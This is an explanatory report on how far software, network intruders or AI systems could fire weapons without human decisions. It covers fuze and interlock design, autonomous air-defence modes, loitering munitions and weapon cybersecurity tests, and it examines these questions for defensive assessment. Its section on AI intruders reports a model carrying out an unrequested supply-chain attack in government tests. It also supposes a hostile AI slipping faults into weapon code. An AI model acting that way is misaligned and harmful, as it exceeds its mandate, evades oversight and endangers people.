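| 1. Autonomous | Control dangerous hardware with no planned opportunity for anyone or anything to step in and prevent an accident | Software fires a launcher as soon as it detects a target |
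| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control dangerous hardware while leaving time for an independent safeguard to act, or show a warning that needs an immediate response | Software turns a launcher, and a separate device can stop it before it points at the crew |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue a command that a separate person or system must complete, with independent backups against failure | Software prepares a launch, and an operator presses the firing button |
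| 4. Influential | Provide safety-related information for decisions, without anyone having to act on it to avoid an accident | Software lists which launchers are loaded |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither control dangerous hardware nor provide safety-related information | Software stores a crew's leave dates |

Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how thoroughly to examine the software. If a failure could kill someone, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of software in the first two categories, and then carry out in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis for the third category, and both the code analysis and the detailed design analysis for the fourth.

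MIL-STD-882E uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, while the standard classifies software by whether anything can intervene before an accident. A missile can therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive, because a pilot chose its target, and still contain a chip whose software is autonomous under the standard. The standard allows autonomous software but requires engineers to examine it more closely.

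Requiring a second party to complete a command doesn't guarantee a human decision. The standard calls this party a "control entity", which the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines as an authorised human or authorised software. Only a human can be a "command entity", which grants that authority and can take it back. Under these definitions, a person could authorise a program at the start of a mission, and the program could then complete each command. An assessor who finds a two-step launch sequence should therefore check whether a person performs the second step.

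### Accidents and valid commands

These standards mainly protect against accidents, including dropped crates, fires, stray currents, wiring faults and crew mistakes. Most of the resulting devices will not stop a valid command that arrives through the proper channel, because they are designed to let such commands through. A shell's fuze responds to the shock and spin of firing in the same way whether the order came from a general or from a forged message. A missile's fuze likewise senses the launch conditions it was designed to sense, whoever ordered the launch.

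The calculation for two independent features also does not apply when somebody causes the failures deliberately. One in 1,000 is how often a part fails by chance. A program that could send both of the signals a weapon requires would be a shared cause of both failures, and their probability would depend on the attacker's access and skill, which tests of springs and switches cannot measure.

Software that got into a depot's computers still couldn't make the bombs stored there explode by ordering them to arm, since properly built fuzes also need the physical conditions of launch. If the designers kept a fuze's safety logic separate from the missile's guidance computer, an intruder in that computer would not automatically control arming. A companion standard, the Department of Defense's *Munition Rocket and Missile Motor Ignition System Design, Safety Criteria for* (2002), sets separate protections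 for rocket motors.

The fuze standard has begun to deal with deliberate interference, but only slightly. The 1998 edition required that heat, radiation and other conditions a fuze could survive not erase or alter its built-in software. It also required tests for "credible software failures" wherever software controlled a safety feature. The foreword to the 2017 edition mentions new guidance on cybersecurity and counterfeit electronics, but describes it as advisory. Separate security tests are needed to determine whether an intruder could get a command accepted. Some nuclear weapons have locks that require a code, but conventional bombs and shells normally do not.

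An assessor can also apply the Army board's approach to software by assuming that hostile software will satisfy every condition that a signal can satisfy, then identifying which safeguards remain. A launch-sensing fuze doesn't count if the software could order a launch, because the launch itself would supply the acceleration. The remaining safeguards are the interlocks that a person must operate by hand.

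### Interlocks in the conventional examples

The US Navy's training manuals describe the switches of several crewed aircraft in some detail. The entries for the other conventional examples give only the usual arrangement, which an assessor would have to check against the manual for the particular model.

| Weapon | Interlocks and steps that need a hand | Conditions that a signal or the launch can satisfy |
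|---|---|---|
| Towed howitzer | Setting the fuze, loading the shell and propellant, pulling the firing cord | The shell's fuze arms after sensing that the gun has fired |
| Crewed fighter | Removing safety pins, setting the master arm switch, pressing the trigger or release button | Release consent, the rack's powered interlock and the fuze's launch sensing |
| Patriot battery | Making the launchers ready; pressing the firing control when the crew has not chosen automatic engagement | The launch command from the control station, then the missile's own launch sensing |
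| Small strike drone | Preparing the warhead and launching the drone | The command to arm, sent over the data link, and any sensing of launch or flight |

A hand-operated interlock protects people only until somebody operates it. A fighter parked with its pins in and its master arm switch at SAFE still has several barriers left. The same jet close to its target may have only the release button left, because the ground crew removed the pins before take-off and the pilot has already selected ARM. As with loading, the protection depends on the state in which the crew normally keeps the weapon.

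Whether software can bypass a switch also depends on the wiring. If the master arm switch physically cuts the power needed to release a bomb, as on the T-45A, software elsewhere in the aircraft can't restore it through that circuit. If a switch only reports its position to a computer, the barrier is no stronger than the computer's software. When a person presses a button in a Patriot control station, the launcher receives an electronic command. An assessor should count the button as a physical barrier only if the launcher can't receive that command in any other way.

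Converting an aircraft to fly without a crew can remove this protection. The QF-16 needed no working master arm switch for its role as a target, but in an armed uncrewed fighter, engineers would have to replace the pilot's switch and button with parts that respond to signals. The racks might need little change, since their interlocks already move on the aircraft's command. Ground crew would still have to pull out the safety pins before each flight, but after take-off nobody would have to operate any of the aircraft's interlocks by hand.

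## Checking whether the weapon can find and attack targets by itself

Even if a computer can move, arm and fire a weapon, a person usually has to find the target. Some weapons can find targets by themselves. These weapons, which navies and air-defence units have used for decades, are the clearest exceptions to the claim that weapons need people.

The software in these weapons mostly works by comparing readings from a radar, camera or other sensor with stored descriptions of targets, such as the shape of a tank or the sound of a submarine. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) traced the technique to the 1970s. The software they reviewed could usually recognise only large, distinctive military objects, and it made many more mistakes in bad weather or against a cluttered background.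 It couldn't learn new kinds of target once in use, so people had to choose them beforehand.

### Automatic air defence

Engineers automated air defence early because people react too slowly to stop some attacks. A cruise missile skimming the sea at nearly the speed of sound may appear over a ship's horizon about 25 km away, which gives the crew less than 90 seconds to respond. Only a few seconds remain before impact once the missile is within range of the gun that serves as the ship's last defence.

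Phalanx, an American weapon that many navies mount on warships, is a gun of this kind. It combines a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon with its own radars and computer. Once the crew switch it to automatic, a search radar detects an object and the computer calculates its path. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the system then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. If several objects meet these conditions, the computer normally starts with the most urgent threat. The gun then fires, and its radar follows the bullets and the target so that the computer can correct the aim. A full magazine lasts about 20 seconds at the highest rate of fire, after which sailors have to reload.

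None of the three checks identifies the object. A friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship at the speed of a missile could pass them all. Larger air-defence systems often identify friendly aircraft by sending a coded radio signal, which those aircraft answer automatically, but guns like Phalanx rarely have this equipment. Even with it, a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. Crews therefore enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and set zones in which it is safe to fire.

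Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and uses missiles. Its radar tracks many objects at once, and its computer checks each object's speed, height, course and any identification reply against rules the crew have entered. Depending on the mode, Aegis either recommends an attack for a person to approve or fires missiles at objects that match the rules unless a person stops it. The navy reserves the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

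A Patriot battery follows a similar sequence on land. Its radar scans a sector of the sky, and the computer uses speed, height and trajectory to classify each object as an aircraft or a type of missile, then ranks the threats by how soon they could hit the defended area. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator intervenes. The crew choose the mode according to the threat and the time available. The classifications can be wrong, as in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

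Active protection systems, which defend tanks by firing at incoming rockets and missiles, have the least time to react. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. Nobody could approve the shot in time. All 17 models they identified were designed to run the whole sequence automatically, although a crew inside the vehicle can switch the system off.

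In automatic mode, software takes over deciding and approving, two of the eight functions in an attack. The crew no longer starts each attack but can stop it. A commander still decides whether to activate the system, and its rules narrowly limit what it can target. A Phalanx, for example, can shoot at something flying towards its ship but cannot search for a building on shore.

### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli drone designed to destroy radars, searches for its targets instead of waiting for them to approach. Israel developed it after successfully using radar-seeking missiles and decoy drones against air defences during the 1982 Lebanon war. By the early 1990s, it could detect and destroy radars. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

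People program the Harpy drone's route, its search area and the radar signals it may attack before launch. The drone flies to the area, switches on a receiver and circles while it checks for a matching signal. When it finds one, it dives at the source and explodes. A later version, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours and move on to secondary targets if it can't find its primary target.

Software can recognise radars easily because they broadcast distinctive signals, so the Harpy drone doesn't need to interpret a picture. But the signals don't show who is nearby. Someone has to judge before launch whether civilians might be in the area, and that judgement could be hours old when the drone attacks.

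Loitering munitions are drones that circle while searching for a target, and people fly most of them remotely. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four in operation that could complete an attack alone, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The last three could also work with a human in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it attacked six Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016.

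Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that could attack on their own, then cancelled them. The reasons included cost, technical problems and unease about the idea. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

The table summarises what people typically set before these weapons attack. The settings vary with the weapon's version and the mission.

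| Weapon | Target type | Area | Time | Human role during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Objects approaching the ship within set speed limits | The last few kilometres around the ship | While the crew leave automatic mode on | Can stop it |
| Aegis in full automatic mode | Objects that match the crew's rules, such as anti-ship missiles | Zones the crew set around the ship | While the crew leave the mode on | Can stop it |
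| Patriot in automatic mode | Missiles or aircraft that match the crew's settings | The sector its radar covers | While the crew leave the mode on | Can stop it |
| Harpy | Radars whose signals match stored ones | A search area programmed before launch | Until it attacks or its flight time runs out | None after launch |

Every weapon in the table still depends on people to prepare it, and the Harpy also needs a crew to launch it.

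### SIPRI's count in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen also tried to count the military systems with autonomous functions. They used open sources to record systems in use or under development in 12 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They noted each system's type, purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous functions. By April 2017 they had recorded 381 systems, and they described the list as incomplete.

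Only 175 of the 381 systems on the list were armed, while 195 were unarmed and the status of the other 11 was unclear. Developers had completed 225 of the systems and were still working on 131. The rest were cancelled or of unknown status.

In 154 systems, software supported at least one step in targeting, from identifying an object to attacking it. They fell into four groups:

| What the software could do | Systems |
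|---|---|
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Help an operator, who decided whether to attack | 50 |
| Help an operator, with no clear evidence on whether it could also attack alone | 31 |
| Find targets from a system not known to carry weapons | 24 |

If all 31 unclear systems could attack by themselves, the total would rise from 49 to 80. In a footnote to the figure of 49, Boulanin and Verbruggen say they couldn't establish from open sources whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The remark fits the 31 unclear systems better, but if it does refer to the 49, that count is less certain than it looks.

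Most of the 49 weapons protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and people generally supervised them. Few went looking for targets, and loitering munitions were the only offensive type that Boulanin and Verbruggen knew could find and attack targets alone. Defensive systems were old and common by 2017, and at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences of some kind.

No public count as broad as SIPRI's seems to have replaced it. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) found no up-to-date review of the different types of autonomous weapon on land, in the air and at sea. Later catalogues have been narrower. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) covers only air defence, and *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) describes a sample of 24 loitering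 munitions from around the world. According to Royal Holloway's summary of the accompanying study, *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*, a human operator authorises strikes by most existing loitering munitions.

### From types to weapons in service

SIPRI's 49 systems make up 28% of its 175 armed ones, but the share of all the world's weapons that can attack by themselves can't be worked out from these figures. SIPRI included only systems with some autonomous function, which excluded rifles, mortars and ordinary towed howitzers. It also counted each model once, regardless of how many units armed forces owned.

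Suppose an army has 100,000 rifles, 400 towed howitzers and 20 automatic close-in guns, and only the close-in guns can find and attack targets by themselves. These guns are one of the army's three weapon types (33%) but only 20 of its 100,420 weapons (about 0.02%). Counting types instead of individual weapons makes them look more than a thousand times as common as they are.

The opposite error is also possible, because a single type of drone may exist in huge numbers. Drones are used up quickly, so the number in stock depends on how long they wait before use:

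drones in stock = drones used per month × average months in stock.

If the same army used 300,000 drones a month and stored each for two weeks before use, it would have about 150,000 in stock. If these were all one model, a software update that let them choose their own targets would make about 60% of the army's weapons able to find and attack targets alone, but would add only one type to the count. People would still have to prepare and launch each drone.

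Deciding which weapons to count is difficult too. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that no test for whether a weapon is fully autonomous is universally accepted, and autonomy is usually a matter of degree. A Patriot battery can attack without human approval in one mode but needs it in another. A count based on what the battery can do would include it, but a count based on how its crew ordinarily uses it might not.

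According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the UN expert group's 2026 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon largely follows the American wording but adds that the attack "results in loss of life". Under a strict reading, this could exclude a Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile with nobody inside but include the same gun if it hit a crewed aircraft. The American definition covers both cases.

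A count of individual weapons should therefore record separately what each can do and how its crew normally use it. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Hand-operated weapons are so numerous that most weapons very likely can't find and attack targets by themselves, but SIPRI's figures don't prove this.

### Evidence about newer drones

Automatic target selection is harder to verify in recent drones than in older air-defence systems, whose automatic modes are well documented. After a strike, investigators may have only wreckage or video. They can tell from an onboard computer like the one found in Zaporizhzhia that a drone was capable of image recognition, but not whether a person or the software chose its target.

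A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish. Bode, in *Autonomous Drones*, writes only that the UN report "suggested" a fully autonomous attack.

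An operator could have selected a target before the link was lost, so the missing connection doesn't settle the dispute. STM's description of how people should use the drone also doesn't establish what its users did in Libya. The incident was plausibly an autonomous attack, but the evidence is too weak to confirm it.

Russia's V2U attack drone is a more likely example. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. Just Security reports that the drone's sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and that it can reportedly use AI to recognise, select and attack targets without an operator. Much of this information comes from Ukraine, which has direct experience of the drone but also has reasons to stress the danger, so independent tests of captured drones would strengthen the claim.

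As reported, the drones in Operation Spiderweb better fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. In June 2025 Ukraine used these small quadcopters, which its agents had brought into Russia by truck, to attack airfields far from the front. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its radio signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify targets and prioritize them. The drones would count as autonomous under the directive only if they could attack something outside the group their operators had selected. The software also depended on people to plan the operation and move the drones into position.

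Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups under a single operator. Just Security judges that the drones could carry out a whole mission by themselves, but users reportedly have a person approve each target. That account comes mainly from the manufacturer, so it is weak evidence of how every unit uses the drones.

An assessor should record both what the Altius can do without a person and how it is normally operated, and check whether human approval is built into the drone or is only a setting or a procedure.

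### CSIS's stricter test

CSIS takes a different view of these weapons and writes that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". "Edge" means on board the drone. CSIS means a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to attack it. By that standard, a drone that flies a programmed route and recognises one kind of target isn't completely autonomous.

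Most of the disagreement comes from this higher standard. The Harpy can satisfy the Pentagon's definition because it selects and attacks radars after launch, but it doesn't work out how to achieve a broader goal. CSIS says Russia has come closest with the V2U. However, CSIS is not entirely consistent, since it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

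The stricter test is useful for judging how far the technology has advanced, but less so for deciding whether a weapon could hurt people without a human choosing the target, since a fairly simple machine can do that. Landmines have done it for generations by exploding when someone steps on them.

A weapon may not need to find targets itself if another computer can supply them. Many missiles fly to coordinates that a person entered earlier, and software with access to maps or surveillance could produce coordinates too. For such a weapon, a lack of onboard target recognition is a weak safeguard. The assessor has to find out where its targeting data comes from and whether a person must accept it.

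### Planned purchases and a new command

The United States may soon buy far more autonomous weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for acquiring drones and similar systems, began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much.

The money was far from certain at the end of 2026. Newsinfo.ru's Russian-language article *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* puts the request at $54.6 billion and says it depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The article is weak evidence for the details of American spending, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) also reports that the start-up money for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command was to come from such a bill,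 and that its passage was in doubt.

Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the proposed $350 billion defence reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defence was more likely to pass. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular defence bill, as Defense Daily's *Rogers Won’t Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC* reports. It is unclear whether that $69 billion included money for autonomous warfare.

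The command did not yet exist in December 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced it on 30 September and created Project Agincourt to prepare for it. According to Vincent, under a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders were to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the annual defence policy bill looked weak in early December.

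Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Special powers over budgets and purchasing might still need legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo.

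Purchases could continue even if the command never opens. In mid-2026 Hegseth put the Pentagon's unmanned and autonomous programmes under a single office that reports to the deputy defence secretary. The office oversees development, buying, fielding and maintenance, and took over supervision of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth wants large numbers of cheap systems alongside expensive ones, and plans to test them in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat.

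Some planned equipment would reduce the need for people in tasks other than the attack itself. The National Law Review reports that the Army's October 2026 order on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles also covers boats for resupply and machines for breaching obstacles. The Air Force is buying uncrewed combat aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril. Newsinfo.ru gives a target of at least 500 aircraft by 2032 and about 1,000 later, but these figures need to be checked against American budget documents. The aircraft have no cockpit, so they would not need to be converted before a computer could fly them.

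The new command is meant to cover both autonomous and robotic systems, so the programme can include remotely piloted drones for which a person selects every target. An assessor therefore can't tell from the size of the budget how many weapons will choose their own targets, and will need to check target selection in each model as it enters service.

Even 1,000 aircraft that could select their own targets would barely change a count of all weapons in service, but they could change a measure based on harm much sooner.

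## Checking whether a network intruder could fire the weapon

A Patriot battery on alert has loaded launchers, electronic controls and an automatic mode that selects targets. Once the crew have made the launchers ready, the battery's main protection against unauthorised software is its computer security. Anyone assessing such a weapon has to find out whether a network intruder could reach the computer that sends the launch command.

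### Four outcomes of a break-in

News reports often call a weapon "hacked" whether an intruder has read its data, disrupted it, controlled its displays or made it fire. Only an intruder who made it fire would have used the weapon.

| Outcome | What the intruder needs | What it could mean for a Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Access to a computer that holds the data, and a way to get the data out | An enemy learns where the battery is and how many missiles it has left |
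| Disrupting the system | The ability to stop one part that the system can't work without | The battery can't defend anything until the crew restore it |
| Controlling displays | Enough knowledge of the system to change what operators see while it keeps running | The crew see an aircraft that isn't there, or miss one that is |
| Making it fire | A path to the firing controls, a command they accept, and a weapon that is loaded and ready | A missile leaves the launcher without the crew's approval |

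An intruder can read data without changing how the system works. Disrupting the battery requires a change, but it can be a crude one. The battery needs its radar, control station and launchers, so stopping any of them may be enough. Controlling a display is harder because the rest of the system has to keep running and the false picture has to look believable. This is a form of deception, since it affects the weapon only if the crew act on what they see.

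An intruder can fire the weapon only if several conditions are all met. The command must reach the right computer in a form it accepts, while the weapon is ready, and before anyone intervenes. If any condition is unmet, for example because a person has to release an interlock by hand, the weapon won't launch. By contrast, breaking one part can be enough to disrupt the system.

The order has exceptions. For example, encryption can keep an intruder from reading a system's data even when a crude attack could still stop the system. In automatic mode, fewer safeguards separate the last two outcomes, because the computer acts on the data without waiting for human approval. The assessor should therefore check every mode that the crew use.

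### Weapons with no internet connection

Weapons are typically not connected directly to the public internet, and several officials in charge of weapon programmes have cited this as a reason to believe they are secure, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

Isolation does help, because someone on the public internet can't send anything directly to an isolated weapon and has to go through another system or rely on a person nearby. Without a steady connection, the intruder also can't see what happened and try again. The largest AI models face a further obstacle because they need data-centre hardware. An AI system without a link to the weapon could at most leave a much simpler program behind, and couldn't correct that program's mistakes.

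But few weapons are completely isolated, since they need data from other equipment to work. GAO reported that weapons connect to the Pentagon's internal networks and sometimes to contractors' networks. Personnel and supply systems, which often have weaker protection, may use the same networks. Some weapons have no network connection of their own but depend on equipment that connects to the internet, such as an electrical system. Even a weapon with no connections receives new data when people maintain or update it.

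A weapon can also become less isolated over time, as happened with the systems whose interfaces Army engineers opened in Operation Jailbreak. GAO had warned in 2018 that connecting a well-protected new system to a poorly protected old one puts the new one at risk. An assessor should therefore trace a weapon's indirect connections too, and repeat the check whenever engineers add a connection.

### The 2018 review

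GAO based its review mainly on reports of security tests that the US military ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, with military test teams acting as attackers. Most of the weapons were in the later stages of development. GAO also interviewed officials from the test organisations and nine weapon programmes.

Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational tests in those years had weaknesses that could have put their missions at risk. Test teams took full or partial control of systems, often with simple tools. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another worked undetected for several weeks. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

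The tests produced examples of the first three outcomes. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data. Another briefly prevented a system from carrying out its mission, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time. A different team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

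GAO describes no test in which anyone made a weapon fire, and it doesn't specify whether "full control" of a system included its firing controls. It also left out details that could identify particular weapons, so the absence of such a test from its report doesn't prove that firing was impossible. The review is strong evidence that attackers could read, disrupt and sometimes manipulate the weapons in these tests, but it doesn't establish whether they could have fired them.

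GAO cautioned that each example applied to one system and that the nine programmes were not a representative sample. Developers may have fixed a weakness before the weapon entered service. GAO also did not assume that untested weapons were more or less secure than tested ones.

The tests could also have missed many weaknesses. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and some networks were off limits. Officials from some weapon programmes argued that the tests exaggerated the danger because testers received information that an enemy wouldn't have. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that enemies don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate more skilled attackers. This reply is convincing when the attacker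 is a hostile state. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses in its weapons.

These results are now several years old. Until around 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks and paid little attention to securing weapons. It then issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides to make weapons more secure, and Congress told it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. In 2018, GAO thought it was too early to tell whether these measures were working.

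### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Later tests continued to find serious problems. In fiscal year 2023, relatively simple cyberattacks sent by radio critically disrupted missions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

DOT&E's latest figures, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), cover 12 systems that it assessed for survivability in the year to September 2025. Survivability broadly means the ability to withstand enemy attacks and continue the mission. DOT&E rated six systems as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, and it attributed the shortfalls mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. An enemy could put a system that fails this assessment out of action, but would not necessarily be able to fire it.

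Six out of 12 is a higher share than in the previous nine years, when DOT&E rated 40 of 132 systems (30%) as survivable. The increase may reflect progress, but the sample is too small to be sure. If each of the 12 had a 30% chance of passing, six or more would still pass about 12% of the time. The office also assesses a different mix of systems each year, and some are easier to protect than others.

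Some networks and subsystems were still off limits to cyber testers, as they had been in the tests that GAO reviewed. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, which covered all kinds of testing.

The office also runs a Cyber Assessment Program, in which teams imitate enemy hackers during military exercises and other events. The program supported more than 70 such events in fiscal year 2025. The teams confirmed that connections between systems can let a local weakness affect other systems. At several military sites, teams testing physical security found weaknesses that would have helped an intruder reach the computers. The security of a weapon isolated from networks therefore also depends on guards and locked doors.

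In the earlier tests that GAO reviewed, operators often noticed nothing, but detection later showed signs of improving. Navy ships with a cyber defence team on board reported more incidents during simulated attacks, though DOT&E still found problems in how ships reported and classified them.

The public usually can't learn how a particular weapon performed in cybersecurity tests. In February 2025, DOT&E put its findings on the cyber survivability of two F-22 fighter systems, including a data link, in a classified report. Without access to such reports, an outsider can tell that US weapons as a group have had serious weaknesses, but not whether a given fighter or Patriot battery still has them.

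It may become harder even for the Pentagon to find out whether an intruder could fire a weapon. In a June 2026 report, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and broadly DOT&E could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The programmes affected include those on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. GAO's findings cover how much checking the Pentagon does, not how well its weapons resist attack. But when weapons are tested less, a lack of reported flaws is weaker evidence that they are secure.

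### AI systems as intruders

By late 2026, AI systems could carry out some network attacks with little human help. In September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version in simulations with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

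Neither result shows that an AI system could control a weapon. Ordinary networks use common products, so an AI system can learn about them from public material and practise on copies. Weapons contain much more specialised equipment, and outsiders can rarely get its documentation or a working example. An attack on an ordinary network also succeeds once the intruder has the data or access it wanted, whereas an intruder that reaches a weapon's controls can fire it only if the weapon is loaded, ready and has no interlock that someone must release by hand.

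GAO pointed out that many weapons use commercial or open-source software and have the same vulnerabilities as any other computer that runs it. Most of the test teams in its review succeeded in their attacks with only low or moderate skill. An AI system with a route into a similar weapon could therefore plausibly read its data or disrupt it, but there is much less public evidence that it could fire the weapon.

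### Software changes as another route

An intruder may be able to get altered software into a weapon in service through a routine update, without breaking into the weapon itself. Isolating the weapon from networks offers little protection against this, because technicians install the update themselves. A technician who unknowingly installed the altered software would have let it in, but wouldn't have moved, loaded or fired anything. If the weapon needed no further human action, the software could then operate it alone.

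Armed forces can't avoid the risk by refusing updates, since many updates repair known weaknesses. Applying them promptly is difficult. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Testing matters because a faulty fix in a missile could be disastrous. Some weapons also have to return to a particular location for updates, so they may operate for long periods with known weaknesses.

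AI tools add to the problem because they can write code faster than people can check it. A tool may introduce a fault by mistake, and a hostile AI system writing code could do so on purpose. A Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", which came into force in September 2026, set rules for AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. Under the instruction, all AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and developers are fully responsible for it.

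Developers must check AI-generated code for security weaknesses, safety problems, logical errors and subtle bugs before adding it to a system. The code goes through the same or similar reviews and tests as human-written code, according to MeriTalk. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used. If a model later turns out to be faulty or hostile, the Pentagon could use these records to find the code it produced.

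The instruction encourages developers to use AI, so the amount of code to review is likely to grow. The protection from the approval rule depends on which functions the Pentagon counts as critical. Launch commands are an obvious case, but software that only shows operators where aircraft are might fall outside the rule, even though an error in it could lead a crew to fire. A reviewer can also miss a well-hidden fault, and the rule works only if developers follow it.

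People could also tamper with approved code before it reaches the weapon. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of the Pentagon's "software factories" (the teams and tools that build its software) and their supply chains. For a Patriot battery, the assessor would need to know who can change the code that sends launch commands, who approves each change, and whether anyone checks that the version on the launcher is the approved one.

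## Checking who must approve the use of conventional weapons

A crew that can fire a weapon still needs permission for most attacks. Several people have to agree, and the commander who holds engagement authority is responsible for the decision. Armed forces created these approvals to keep their own soldiers within the law and the battle plan. The approvals stop a hostile program only if the weapon can't fire until a person has acted on them. An assessor has to find out who approves an attack, whether they approve each target or a whole mission, and whether the weapon can fire without their approval.

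### From a request to permission to fire

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films soldiers carrying ammunition into a warehouse on the edge of a town, and an American headquarters considers sending a fighter jet to bomb it. Other armed forces use different names for the steps in deciding on a strike, but most follow a similar sequence.

The staff start with the rules of engagement, which are orders from political leaders and senior commanders on when, where and against whom a unit may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law. They may forbid attacks near a border, for example, or require a general to decide whether to attack certain targets.

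Analysts then have to identify the target, and US forces generally require reasonable certainty that it is a lawful military one. The analysts compare the drone's video with other intelligence and with lists of hospitals, schools and other protected places. This step can fail if the records are wrong. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

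Planners also estimate how many civilians the attack might harm. The American method has five levels, and planners go only as far as the case requires. At the lower levels, they check whether any civilian buildings stand within the area the weapon could damage. If so, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuze setting or another direction of attack. At the highest level, they estimate the number of casualties from the type of building and the time of day. A high estimate usually sends the decision to a more senior commander.

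The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula can weigh one against the other, so a military lawyer advises the commander on whether the attack would be lawful. The commander may reject the advice but remains responsible for the result. Lawyers also review each new type of weapon before the armed forces adopt it.

Finally, the commander with engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. If friendly troops are near the warehouse, the pilot also needs clearance from a controller who can see or track them. The pilot can still break off the attack, for instance after noticing a bus outside the building.

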